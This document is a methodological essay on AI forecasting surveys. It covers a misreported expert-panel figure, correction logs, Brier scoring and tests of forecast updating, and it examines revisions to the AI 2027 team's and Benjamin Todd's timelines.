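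The best-documented reporting error in AI forecasting comes from the first survey of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in summer 2025. In December 2030, the institute plans to ask the panel whether slow, moderate or rapid progress best describes what has happened to AI. In the rapid scenario, for example, AI can write a Pulitzer-worthy novel, and no freelance software engineer can outperform it. In the survey, experts forecast what percentage of panelists would choose each scenario, and their average for "rapid" was 23%.

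When Murphy and colleagues published the results on 10 November 2025, they wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario. In two footnotes, they wrote that the question asked for the probability that panelists would choose that scenario. The question's exact wording was in the appendix. An expert's three answers add up to 100% whether they are shares or probabilities, so nothing in the data looked wrong.

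A reader outside the institute compared the results with the appendix and raised the problem on an online forum within two weeks. A member of the research team at first defended presenting the answers as probabilities. A second reader then worked through the arithmetic and discussed it with the team. By 2 December, the institute had reworded the report and its online announcement to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Readers could find the mistake only because the institute had published the full question.

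The correction didn't reach everyone who had seen the original figure. Gizmodo reported in *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* that experts gave technology leaders' rapid timeline only a 23% chance, and a copy of the article saved in April 2026 still contained that claim. Organisers who correct a published figure should also write to the journalists and researchers who have quoted it.

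### One belief, three different answers

The report and its appendix between them contained three different questions:

- How likely is rapid progress?
- How likely is the panel to say that progress was rapid?
- What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. They expect the panel to say "rapid" 90% of the time if it happens and 20% of the time if it doesn't. The probability that the panel says "rapid" is then

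0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361, or about 36%.

The expert should therefore put 23% on rapid progress but 36% on the panel saying so. The second figure would be higher even if the panel weren't biased towards "rapid". If the panel is wrong 10% of the time whether or not progress is rapid, the expert should put 28% on it saying "rapid". This is because the expert thinks progress will probably not be rapid, so most of the panel's expected mistakes are cases where it wrongly says "rapid".

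Experts' forecasts of the panel's verdict could be much higher than their belief in rapid progress itself. Suppose every expert expected the panel to find rapid progress 90% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it hadn't, and their average forecast that the panel would find it was 23%. Their average belief in rapid progress would be only (0.23 − 0.20) ÷ (0.90 − 0.20), or about 4%. If they instead expected the panel to be wrong 10% of the time either way, it would be about 16%. The survey didn't ask experts how reliable they thought the panel would be, so nobody can make this conversion for the real answers.

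Asking for a share changes the task again, because the expert now has to predict a quantity. Suppose another expert also thinks rapid progress is 23% likely, and expects 80% of panelists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't. Murphy and colleagues planned to score single-number forecasts by their squared error, which rewards people for giving their average expectation. This expert's average is 0.23 × 80% + 0.77 × 10%, or about 26%, a share they don't expect to see in either case. If the score used the absolute error instead, the best answer would be 10%, but few people would work out either answer in the middle of a survey.

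Two experts with very different beliefs can also give the same share, 23%. One may be certain that progress will be moderate and that 23% of panelists will call it rapid anyway. The other may see a 23% chance of a leap so dramatic that the whole panel would choose "rapid", and expect nobody to choose it otherwise.

### Why rewording the report was not enough

Members of the research team gave good reasons for asking experts to forecast the panel's votes. People in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, so nobody could score a direct forecast of rapid progress. The institute can, however, count the panel's votes. They also argued that a group's verdict is more trustworthy than one person's. An expert who will call progress rapid whatever happens can still give a useful forecast of what their colleagues will say.

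These are reasons to ask about the panel's verdict, but they don't justify reporting the answer as the expert's own belief. Nobody can tell from a single number whether an expert doubts that progress will be rapid or doubts that the panel will recognise it.

The team also pointed out that several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings, so the error had little effect on the report as a whole. That is fair, and the critics agreed that the other results could stand. But only a few of the 18 questions covered AI progress in general, and the 23% figure was easy for journalists to quote.

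The new wording made the report match the question, but it couldn't show which question the respondents had answered. They had to read about three pages of scenarios after the question, with no reminder at the end that the answer should be a share. One superforecaster who took the survey wrote publicly that he had misread the question. The researchers themselves mistook the share for a probability when they wrote up the results, so other respondents probably did too. Murphy and colleagues had already dropped a question about AI in schools from their analysis because forecasters had interpreted it in opposite ways.

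If researchers asked respondents months later what they had meant, the answers would depend on memory. Researchers could instead randomly assign panel members to answer either the original question or a direct one about the probability of rapid progress. This would show how much the wording matters now, but not what each person meant in 2025.

One reader suggested asking each expert for their own probability, the probability that each scenario will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid. The institute could score the last two answers and keep the first as a record of what the expert believes.

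In its economics survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants for the probability that each scenario would be an expert panel's most common choice, and told them to consider both how far AI might advance and how much experts might disagree about it. This wording is clearer, but the answer is still a forecast of a vote. The institute nevertheless summarised the result as economists giving an exceptionally rapid scenario a 14% chance. It was more careful with the panel's 2026 question about artificial general intelligence, and reported the result as a forecast of the panel's opinion.

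### The missing slower scenario

The reader who first spotted the misreported share had also complained that the three scenarios left out slower progress. Even in the slow scenario, by the end of 2030 AI can handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Respondents who expected less than this had no scenario to choose. The reader also worried that calling this scenario "slow" would make respondents treat it as the least progress possible.

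A member of the team replied that respondents had to choose the best match, so "slow" included anything slower than that scenario. More scenarios would also have made a long question longer. The team member agreed that anyone reporting the results should always mention that the chosen scenario is only the best match of the three.

That defence works if readers treat "slow" as a category with no lower limit. The average expert expected 28% of panelists to choose it, but this figure doesn't measure how many would do so because AI had barely improved. The scenario also combines abilities that may advance at different speeds. Some people told the team that AI had already reached it, while the critic thought AI was very unlikely to do so by 2030.

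Organisers can explain the limitation in the report and add a slower scenario to a later survey. They can't correct the old answers, because nobody knows how people would have divided their forecasts among four options.

### Wrong numbers in the background material

The experts' background material can also contain mistakes. In the same survey, experts forecast employment in white-collar, blue-collar and service jobs. The table for blue-collar jobs gave a 2024 total of 4,530,000, but the figures above it add up to about 4,178,000. The growth rate printed underneath, 2.67%, was correct, but anyone who calculated growth from the totals would have got 11%.

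Murphy and colleagues kept the wrong total in the published questionnaire and gave the right one in a footnote. This was good practice, because the experts had answered with the wrong total in front of them. But they attached the same footnote to the white-collar table, where 4,530,000 was the correct total. A second person should check every correction against the original data.

Sometimes a figure changes after the survey because its source has improved. Experts forecasting how much Americans would use generative AI at work saw a baseline of 2% of work hours. A later version of the source study implied about 4.1%. The median expert forecast 18% for 2030, nine times the baseline they saw but about four times the newer one. The report used the newer figure and disclosed the old one. Readers need both, because experts who had seen 4.1% might have given a higher forecast.

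### A missing day in the scores

Organisers can correct a calculation even after the outcome is known, as long as they keep the original forecasts and the scoring rule. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the US agency whose earlier tournament had tested the IDEA protocol, did this during its Geopolitical Forecasting Challenge. According to a notice to competitors on HeroX, a platform for prize competitions, a routine audit found that the software had left out the first day's forecast on each question. If a question opened on 1 January, the first score should have used the last forecast submitted before 2:01 pm on 2 January, but the software started a day later.

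Suppose a question is open for five days and the event happens. A forecaster gives it a 50% chance on the first day and 80% on each of the other four. The daily Brier scores are 0.25 and then 0.04 four times, which average 0.082. Without the first day, the average is 0.04, which makes the forecaster look much better.

The error generally changed competitors' average scores over the whole competition by no more than 0.01. When the organisers recalculated the scores, the winners of one award stayed the same, but two more people qualified for another. The organisers added them as winners and used the corrected scores for later awards.

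They didn't have to change any forecasts, because the mistake was in the software. They could have caught it before awarding any prizes by testing the software on a few invented forecasts they had scored by hand.

Organisers can correct a calculation, but they can't use the correction to choose a new rule. If the protocol specifies the median and they published the mean by mistake, they should replace it with the median. If the protocol specifies the mean and they later decide that the median would have been wiser, they can publish both, but the mean remains the official result.

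### Questions that nobody can resolve

Sometimes the promised data never arrive, as happened with the question about stranded turtles in the Great Barrier Reef study. Murphy and colleagues wrote fallbacks into their questions for such cases. For a forecast of scores on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, they planned to pay for a test on the April 2025 version if its developer later changed the problems. If that was impossible, they would consult at least three outside experts.

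A fallback can be unclear too. For the question about slow, moderate and rapid progress, the institute promised to recruit a similar panel in 2030 if the original was unavailable or its composition had changed "significantly". The question described the panel as 40% computer scientists and 10% economists. Of the 339 experts in the published report, 22% were computer scientists and 20% were economists. Enrolment may have changed, or the institute may have classified people differently, but it should decide well before 2030 whether this difference counts as a significant change.

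If no fallback works, the organisers should cancel the question for everyone before they calculate scores. If they decided after seeing the scores, they could keep or drop the question to favour their preferred forecasters. The estimates stay unchanged, and the cancelled question stays in the record with an explanation.

### A correction log

Organisers can handle most mistakes with five rules:

1. Keep the original, whether it is an estimate, a question or a published report.
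2. Log every change with its date, the reason, and the names or code names of the people who requested and approved it.
3. Ask the expert about a suspected slip before anyone knows the outcome, and don't suggest an answer.
4. Calculate the aggregate with the original estimate and again with the corrected one.
5. Never alter an estimate after the outcome is known.

Suppose seven experts estimate a risk at 1%, 2%, 3%, 5%, 5%, 8% and 80%, and the last one confirms that they meant 8%. Correcting the entry lowers the mean from 14.9% to 4.6%, while the median stays at 5%. The log below records this invented case and shows how the institute's correction of the 23% figure would look in the same format.

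| Date | Item | Original | Corrected | Reason | Effect on the aggregate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May 2026 | Expert 7, question 3 | 80% | 8% | Typing slip, confirmed by the expert before the outcome | Mean falls from 14.9% to 4.6%; median unchanged |
| By 2 December 2025 | Report on the rapid scenario | 23% chance of the scenario | 23% of panelists will choose it | The text didn't match the question | None |

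The organisers should publish the log with the results and give each corrected report a new version number. If they published a hash of the original file, they should leave that file untouched and store the corrections in a separate one.

### When an expert calls a changed belief a slip

Suppose that in April an expert gives a 3% chance that an AI system will pass some test by December. In October, after an impressive new release, they write to say that they meant 30%. If the system passes, the change would improve their Brier score from 0.94 to 0.49. They may be protecting their reputation, or they may misremember what they believed in April.

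If an expert says in October that the 3% they gave in April should have been 30%, the organisers should compare the claim with what the expert wrote at the time. If the expert gave a range of 20% to 45% and described the event as "quite possible", 3% was almost certainly a slip. An answer to a related question, such as a 25% chance of the system passing a harder test by the same date, would also suggest a slip. If the range was 1% to 8% and the written reason called the event very unlikely, the expert has changed their mind, and the organisers should log 30% as an October revision and keep it out of the April aggregate.

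If the evidence doesn't settle whether an estimate was a mistake, the original should remain the official estimate, and the organisers should log the disputed number and publish the aggregate with and without the proposed correction. Someone with no stake in the forecast should decide whether to correct the estimate, preferably without knowing how the correction would affect the result.

After the outcome is known, even a convincing claim of a mistake should not change the official score. Experts are more likely to look for slips in forecasts that failed than in those that did well by accident, so correcting only the slips they report would make the panel look more accurate than it was. The organisers can attach a note to the score and publish an unofficial corrected score, but this will still seem unfair to an expert who did mistype a number.

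Organizers can make late corrections rarer by sending each expert a copy of their answers on the day the survey closes and giving them a few days to report mistakes.

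## Judging a series of revised forecasts

When organisers keep every estimate and log every correction, they have a series of forecasts for each question. The pattern of changes can reveal bad updating, sometimes before anyone knows the outcome. But a series can keep moving in one direction, or swing up and down, without the forecaster having made a mistake.

### Why revisions should not be predictable

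Suppose an expert gives a 40% chance that an AI system will pass some test this year. Next week, a laboratory will publish early results. Good results would raise the forecast to 70%, and bad results would lower it to 20%. These numbers are consistent only if the expert sees a 40% chance of good results, because 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20% = 40%. If the expert thinks good results are 60% likely, next week's forecast will be 50% on average, so today's forecast should already be 50%.

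The same reasoning applies to any piece of news. Today's probability is the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each one is. An expert who expects, on average, to raise a forecast later should raise it now.

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, tested whether forecasters use all the information they have. If they do, their past revisions shouldn't help predict their next one. He examined forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, and in 50 of 51 tests, revisions tended to follow earlier ones in the same direction. In an earlier study of about 1,200 forecast adjustments made between 1978 and 1982, Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984) found that forecasters absorbed news slowly and seemed to dislike large, sudden changes. A forecaster who cuts a growth forecast by half a point three times looks steadier than one who cuts it by a point and a half at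 once, but the first may have had the same information from the start.

In *Probability Forecasts Made at Multiple Lead Times*, Regnier extended the idea to probabilities that forecasters revise many times before a single event. Regnier applied it to the US National Hurricane Center's wind-speed probabilities and to statistical election forecasts, and found evidence that both could be improved without any new information.

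The rule concerns the average revision, which can differ from what usually happens. Suppose a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe in the next three weeks, and has a 50% chance of making one each week. His chance of winning starts at 12.5%. If he gets through each week, it rises to 25%, then 50%, then 100%. Each of these forecasts was correct, because his chance was as likely to fall to zero each week as to double. But someone who looks only at this winning campaign sees three rises in a row and may wrongly conclude that the forecaster updated too slowly.

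Questions with a deadline often work the other way round: a long run of small reductions is normal, with an occasional jump to 100%.

### Measuring movement

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, propose a test that also takes the size of each revision into account. They measure two things:

- movement, the sum of the squared changes in the probability
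- uncertainty, *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

Over many questions, movement should on average equal the fall in uncertainty. The proof needs only the rule about expected values. If a forecast changes from *p* to *q*, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*).

The expected value of *q* is *p*, so the right side is zero on average. The same holds for each later change, and so for the whole series.

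A forecast that starts at 20% and is revised until the outcome is certain should have an average total movement equal to its initial uncertainty, 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. For example, someone who learns the answer all at once will jump to 100% one time in five, a movement of 0.8² = 0.64, and drop to 0% the other four times, a movement of 0.2² = 0.04. The average is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16.

Suppose two experts both start at 20% and the event happens. The first expert's forecasts are 20%, 50%, 30%, 60% and 100%, so the movement is

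0.3² + 0.2² + 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.38.

This is more than twice the expected 0.16. If the expert's forecasts on other questions look similar, they may be overreacting to each piece of news or forgetting older evidence when new evidence arrives.

The second expert goes from 20% to 100% in eight steps of ten percentage points. The movement is 8 × 0.1² = 0.08, half the expected amount. If this is typical of the expert's forecasts, the expert may be giving new evidence too little weight or holding on to a first impression.

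### Why one path proves nothing

A perfect forecaster could also produce the eight equal steps. For example, a project might have to pass eight stages in order, where failing any of them ends it. The forecast starts at 20%. The project has a two-thirds chance of passing the first stage, which would raise the forecast to 30%, and otherwise the forecast drops to zero. If passing each later stage also raises the forecast by ten points, the project succeeds one time in five, and whenever it does, the forecast rises in exactly these eight steps. When the project fails, the forecast makes a larger drop, which brings the average movement up to 0.16.

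This is also why organisers have to include questions on which the event didn't happen. The movement of 0.33 in the politician's winning campaign is three times the expected 0.11 only because it excludes the campaigns that ended in a gaffe.

The zigzag path is weak evidence too. By one of Augenblick and Rabin's formulas, a single forecast that starts at 20% would need a movement of about 2.2 to reject good updating at the 5% level. The formula is cautious, but the zigzag path's movement of 0.38 is far below that threshold. Augenblick and Rabin also show that even a tiny movement on one question can't establish that someone updates too little.

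The test needs a lot of data. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who moderately overreacted to news. The test detected the overreaction 10% of the time with 10 series of forecasts and 62% of the time with 100. A panel forecasting AI that has revisited only a handful of questions can't learn much from it.

The test is also poor at detecting a bad starting point. When simulated forecasters began at 60% instead of the correct 50% but updated properly afterwards, the test detected the error in only 6% of trials using 100 series each, about as often as it gives a false alarm. A panel could therefore update sensibly for years from a wrong starting estimate without failing the test.

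Carelessness also adds movement. If an expert's answers vary at random around their real belief with a standard deviation of five percentage points, each change adds about 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 to the total movement. Over 12 monthly changes, this adds 0.06, more than a third of the expected movement for a question that starts at 20%. Blank forms could therefore make experts appear to overreact to news.

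Augenblick and Rabin ran the test on forecasts that 3,408 people made about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasts moved 20% more than they should have. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half, especially if they forecast often. For random errors to explain the excess, their standard deviation would have to be about 13 percentage points for forecasts near 50%, which Augenblick and Rabin consider implausibly large. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much, and a baseball website's automatic forecasts moved 7% too little.

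Nordhaus's forecasters reacted too slowly, while these people moved too much. One possible explanation is that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence, as Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets (*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*). On an AI panel, the same expert might move too far after a company's impressive demonstration and not far enough after a careful test.

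### How often good forecasters update

*Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020), the largest study of how forecasters revise their estimates, followed 515 people in the US intelligence community's forecasting tournament, which ran from 2011 to 2015. They worked alone, without seeing anyone else's forecasts, and could update whenever they liked. The 481 questions were typically open for about three months.

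The average person made two forecasts per question, a first estimate and one update, and changed the probability by 20 percentage points at a time. Superforecasters, who worked in teams after earning the title, made about five forecasts per question and changed their probabilities by 11 points at a time.

To check whether these habits predicted accuracy, the researchers randomly split each person's questions in half, measured updating on one half and accuracy on the other, and repeated this with 50 different splits. This kept a lucky run on a few questions from affecting both measures. The table divides the forecasters at the median for update frequency (1.6 forecasts per question) and update size (19 points). The study's Brier scores run from 0 to 2, so the table halves them to fit the 0-to-1 scale.

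| Updating habit | People | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Small, frequent changes | 164 | 0.146 |
| Large, frequent changes | 93 | 0.187 |
| Small, infrequent changes | 94 | 0.197 |
| Large, infrequent changes | 164 | 0.216 |

The forecasters who made small, frequent revisions were clearly the most accurate. They were also the best calibrated, and the best at giving high probabilities to events that happened and low ones to events that didn't.

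People who made small changes were more accurate from their first forecast, so they had less to correct later. People who updated often were no more accurate than the rest at first, but their final forecasts were much better.

The researchers also counted how often people re-entered the same probability. These confirmations made up 19% of the average person's forecasts, and people who made more of them were slightly less accurate. An expert survey can still keep a "reviewed, no change" box, because the association was weak and was not statistically significant among superforecasters. Confirming a forecast was also optional in the tournament, since forecasts stood until someone changed them, but survey organisers need to know whether an expert looked at the question again.

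### Whether updating makes people accurate

Frequent updaters logged in more often, clicked on more news links and attempted more questions. They also knew more about politics and scored higher on a test of open-mindedness. Their accuracy may therefore come from following the news, and their frequent updates may only reflect that habit. If so, paying less diligent forecasters to update every week might not make them any more accurate.

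Effort doesn't explain the advantage of small changes as easily, because forecasters who made them read no more news than others and logged in less often. But they did better on tests of reasoning. Atanasov and colleagues think these forecasters made small changes because their first estimates were good and they knew it.

The researchers recalculated each person's final forecast as if every change had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller changes made the scores up to 4% worse, while changes 20% to 30% larger improved them by only 0.3%. Telling forecasters to make small updates is therefore bad advice, even though the people who make small updates are better forecasters.

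This can be true even though tournament forecasts moved too much, a pattern Atanasov and colleagues also found in their own data. A forecaster who goes from 30% to 60%, back to 40% and then to 70% has moved a lot, but may still have ended up too low.

The best causal evidence comes from an experiment in which the organisers gave an hour of training to a randomly chosen half of the participants. The training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, combine several sources and update on new evidence. Trained participants were 8% to 10% more accurate. Their revisions were 12% smaller and about 15% more frequent, although the difference in frequency could have been due to chance.

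The researchers estimated that smaller changes accounted for 29% of the benefit of training and more frequent changes for 17%. These percentages are less certain than the overall benefit, because the researchers assigned training at random but not updating habits. If training improved people's first estimates, it would have made their later changes smaller anyway. An experiment that randomly asked some people to review their forecasts every week and others every two months would test the effect of frequency more directly.

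Atanasov and colleagues also warn that their findings may not apply where a single result can greatly change a forecast, as in a clinical trial. This is often the case in AI forecasting. Someone who moves from 10% to 50% after seeing a new system's test results may be responding correctly, so an organiser shouldn't treat the size of the change as a sign of poor skill.

### How scoring changes the verdict

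Suppose an event happens after a question has been open for 100 days. Anna gives 30% on the first day and never changes it. Ben also gives 30% but moves to 80% halfway through. Clara makes her only forecast halfway through, at 80%. Their Brier scores depend on which days count:

| | Anna | Ben | Clara |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over the days with a forecast | 0.49 | 0.265 | 0.04 |
| Snapshot on day 1 | 0.49 | 0.49 | no forecast |
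| Snapshot on day 75 | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

Clara has by far the best average, but only because she skipped the days when the question was hard. Anna and Ben did equally well on the first day, so Ben's average is better either because he updated well after that or because he was allowed to update and Anna wasn't. If Anna was on a panel that froze its estimates and Ben used a website that let him change his daily, comparing their averages doesn't show who is the better forecaster.

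If the event hadn't happened, Anna would have scored 0.09 and Ben 0.365. Updating helps only when people move the right way.

A fair comparison of forecasters needs a snapshot of everyone's forecasts at the same moment, when all of them could have seen the same evidence. Several snapshots are better, because the first shows who understood the question early and later ones show who learned from the news. Monthly or yearly expert surveys produce these snapshots automatically if the organisers repeat the questions.

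Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes both approaches. The site normally averages a person's score over the whole life of a question, counting the time before their first forecast as zero, which on its scale is no better than chance. It also calculates "spot scores", which use only the forecast in place at one specified time. This is usually when the site reveals the crowd's forecast, so nobody can do well by copying it.

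Averages can also reward dishonesty if a question closes as soon as the event happens. Suppose a question is open for 100 days, but the event can happen only on day 10, with a probability of 10%. An honest forecaster says 10% for ten days and then 0% if nothing has happened. This forecaster scores 0.81 if the event happens and 0.001 if it doesn't, for an expected score of 0.082. Someone who says 50% for the first ten days and then 0% scores 0.25 or 0.025 in the same two cases, for an expected score of 0.048. The dishonest forecast gets the better (lower) expected score because the penalty for those ten days is averaged over all 100 days if the event doesn't happen, but over only ten if it does.

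Metaculus avoids this by still counting the days after an early closure and scoring each as zero. Organisers who use Brier scores can do the same by dividing by the full 100 days even when a question closes early. The honest forecaster's expected score is then 0.009 and the other's is 0.025.

Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, object to ordinary averages for another reason. Forecasting gets easier as the resolution date approaches, so a late mistake is better evidence of poor judgment than an early one. They propose a Brier score that gives later errors more weight. When they applied it to 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from a four-year tournament, the forecasters' rankings changed, and training and teamwork no longer clearly improved performance.

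Their rule suits a competition to find people with good judgment. It suits AI risk less well, because a government preparing for a dangerous capability needs an accurate forecast years ahead and gains little from one that becomes accurate in the last month. The organisers should choose the weights before collecting any forecasts, since the choice can affect whether a method seems to work.

### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

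Few AI forecasters have published as many dated revisions, with reasons, as the AI Futures Project, which is a small modelling team rather than an elicited panel. Its members build a model together, discuss its inputs and then publish their own dates, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between people who answered separately.

In April 2025, the group published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI takes over coding and then advances to superintelligence during 2027. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland explains that the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. Lifland's own medians in April 2025 were later, at 2030 for a superhuman coder and 2031 for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental work. Many readers, however, took the scenario as a forecast that these advances would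 probably happen in 2027.

He pushed the second date later, to 2033 in July 2025 and to 2035 in November, partly because the team had corrected and rebuilt its model. Some evidence at the time also pointed to slower progress than people had feared. In August, Greenblatt (2025) wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that there had been good arguments for expecting very fast progress that year, but that progress had been only somewhat faster than before.

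In 2026, the dates moved forward again. The table shows the median dates for the Automated Coder milestone, when a leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

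Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave several reasons for the April change. New measurements showed that AI systems had continued a fast trend in METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, so the team shortened its estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 or 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, from tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year. He made this second change on his own judgment, after seeing an impressive new model, rather than from new measurements.

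By August, the team had two more methods, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on how much AI speeds up programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain the second with a simple formula:

months remaining = doubling time × log₂[(speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (current speed-up − 1)]

Changing one uncertain input can move a forecast by a year or more. Kokotajlo thought that AI was making programmers twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20 times. The gain would then take 5 × log₂(19 ÷ 1), or about 21 months, to grow from 1 to 19, which gives a date of May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's employees implied a doubling time of 3.6 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027. But METR had found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times in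 a study it thought was biased downwards. Starting from 1.2 and keeping the five-month doubling time gives a date in 2029.

The team had said in advance that such evidence could matter. In the LessWrong forum discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, a team member said that revenue, a faster METR trend and studies of programmers' speed might move the forecast dates earlier. This weakens the suspicion that the team chose its new methods because they gave an exciting answer.

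The November update's 2027 date can't simply be added to the table, because it was for a different milestone, AI that replaces the best human researchers. But such an AI could presumably replace programmers too, so Lifland's date for an Automated Coder must have moved by about two years in less than three months. Lifland and colleagues made the change after calculating from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times, five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on that measure.

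The group's comparisons of the world with its scenario also need care. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They later raised this to about 75%, and in August the estimate was 70% to 90%. These figures cover a range of predictions, so they don't contradict the November figure of "five months ahead", which covers only how much AI speeds up AI research.

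Lifland's revisions look more like the zigzag path than the steady drift of the eight equal steps. He moved his forecast later twice in 2025 and earlier three times in 2026. The movement test can't show whether he overreacted, because it works on probabilities, which always lie between 0 and 1. Augenblick and Rabin show that no similar limit exists for a number such as a date. A median date can also drift predictably without any error, for example when it moves later because the event hasn't happened yet.

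If each update had included the probability of an Automated Coder by the end of 2027, 2028 and 2030, readers could have run the test. The ranges already help a little. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive before October 2070. His November position was a large change, but he had not ruled it out in August.

### Todd's 18 months of forecasts

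Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025, scored his own forecasts and other people's in October 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress most, AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

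His five formal forecasts were more bullish than most of the panel's:

| Question | Todd's forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 6 hours | On track |
| Share of work tasks done with AI, 2027 | 12% | 5.7% at the end of 2025 |
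| Revenue of leading AI companies, end of 2026 | $225 billion | Possibly too high |

The last three were within the ranges Todd had given, and both forecasts that missed were far too low. Other forecasters did worse on some questions. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this only a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

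He didn't find underestimates in every area. Like most forecasters, he had correctly expected no large effect on economic growth or employment by now.

Scoring forecasts before their deadline favours the conclusion that people were too cautious. A benchmark score can pass a December forecast in January, which proves the forecast too low, but no forecast can be proven too high until the deadline. In October 2026 this matters little for the two benchmark questions, because AI is so far ahead on them, but it matters more for forecasts about 2030. Todd also chose which forecasts to discuss, and five questions from one person are too few to measure anyone's skill.

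His explanations are more informative than the score. In early 2025, he didn't know whether a faster trend that had begun in 2024 would continue, so many of his forecasts were halfway between the fast trend and the older, slower one. He also misunderstood how benchmark scores grow, treating a rise from 2% to 4% as similar to one from 10% to 12% when it was closer to one from 10% to 20%. He says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate.

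### Slow updating or surprising news

Todd's two explanations should be judged differently. If the fast and slow trends had seemed equally likely, a forecast halfway between them was reasonable, even though it would be too low on nearly every benchmark if the fast trend continued and too high on nearly every one if it didn't. The many misses would then come from a single surprise about the trend. His other explanation, that he misread how scores grow, describes an error of reasoning that he could have found without any news.

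The number of questions on which forecasters were too low is a poor measure of how badly they update. If the errors on any two questions have a correlation of 0.5, 40 questions give about as much information about the average error as two independent questions (40 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.5) ≈ 2). The true correlation may be higher, because scores in mathematics, programming and general knowledge all rise when companies train better models.

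Errors from different periods are more useful, because forecasters had time to learn in between. Participants in the 2022 persuasion tournament underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, and members of the expert panel did the same in 2025. This is some evidence of slow updating, since the panel could see by then how fast AI had progressed on earlier benchmarks. But if each period's surprise were equally likely to go either way, two in a row would still match half the time, and three in a row a quarter of the time. Lifland's moves towards later dates in 2025 also show that careful forecasters did not see all the news as pointing the same way.

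The panel's rise in expected AI impact between 2025 and 2026 can't show whether experts are updating slowly or responding to surprising news either, because it is a single revision and Nordhaus's test requires at least two in a row. Slow updating is the more likely explanation if experts who raised their forecasts in one survey tend to raise them again in the next, including on questions about technologies other than AI. A run of surprising AI news should move forecasts on AI questions together without affecting the others.

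Organisers could also ask experts directly for the probability they expect to report in six months, averaged over everything that might happen, alongside today's probability. An expert who says 30% now but expects an average of 40% should either change the 30% or explain the difference, and the organisers can ask for that explanation before the survey closes.
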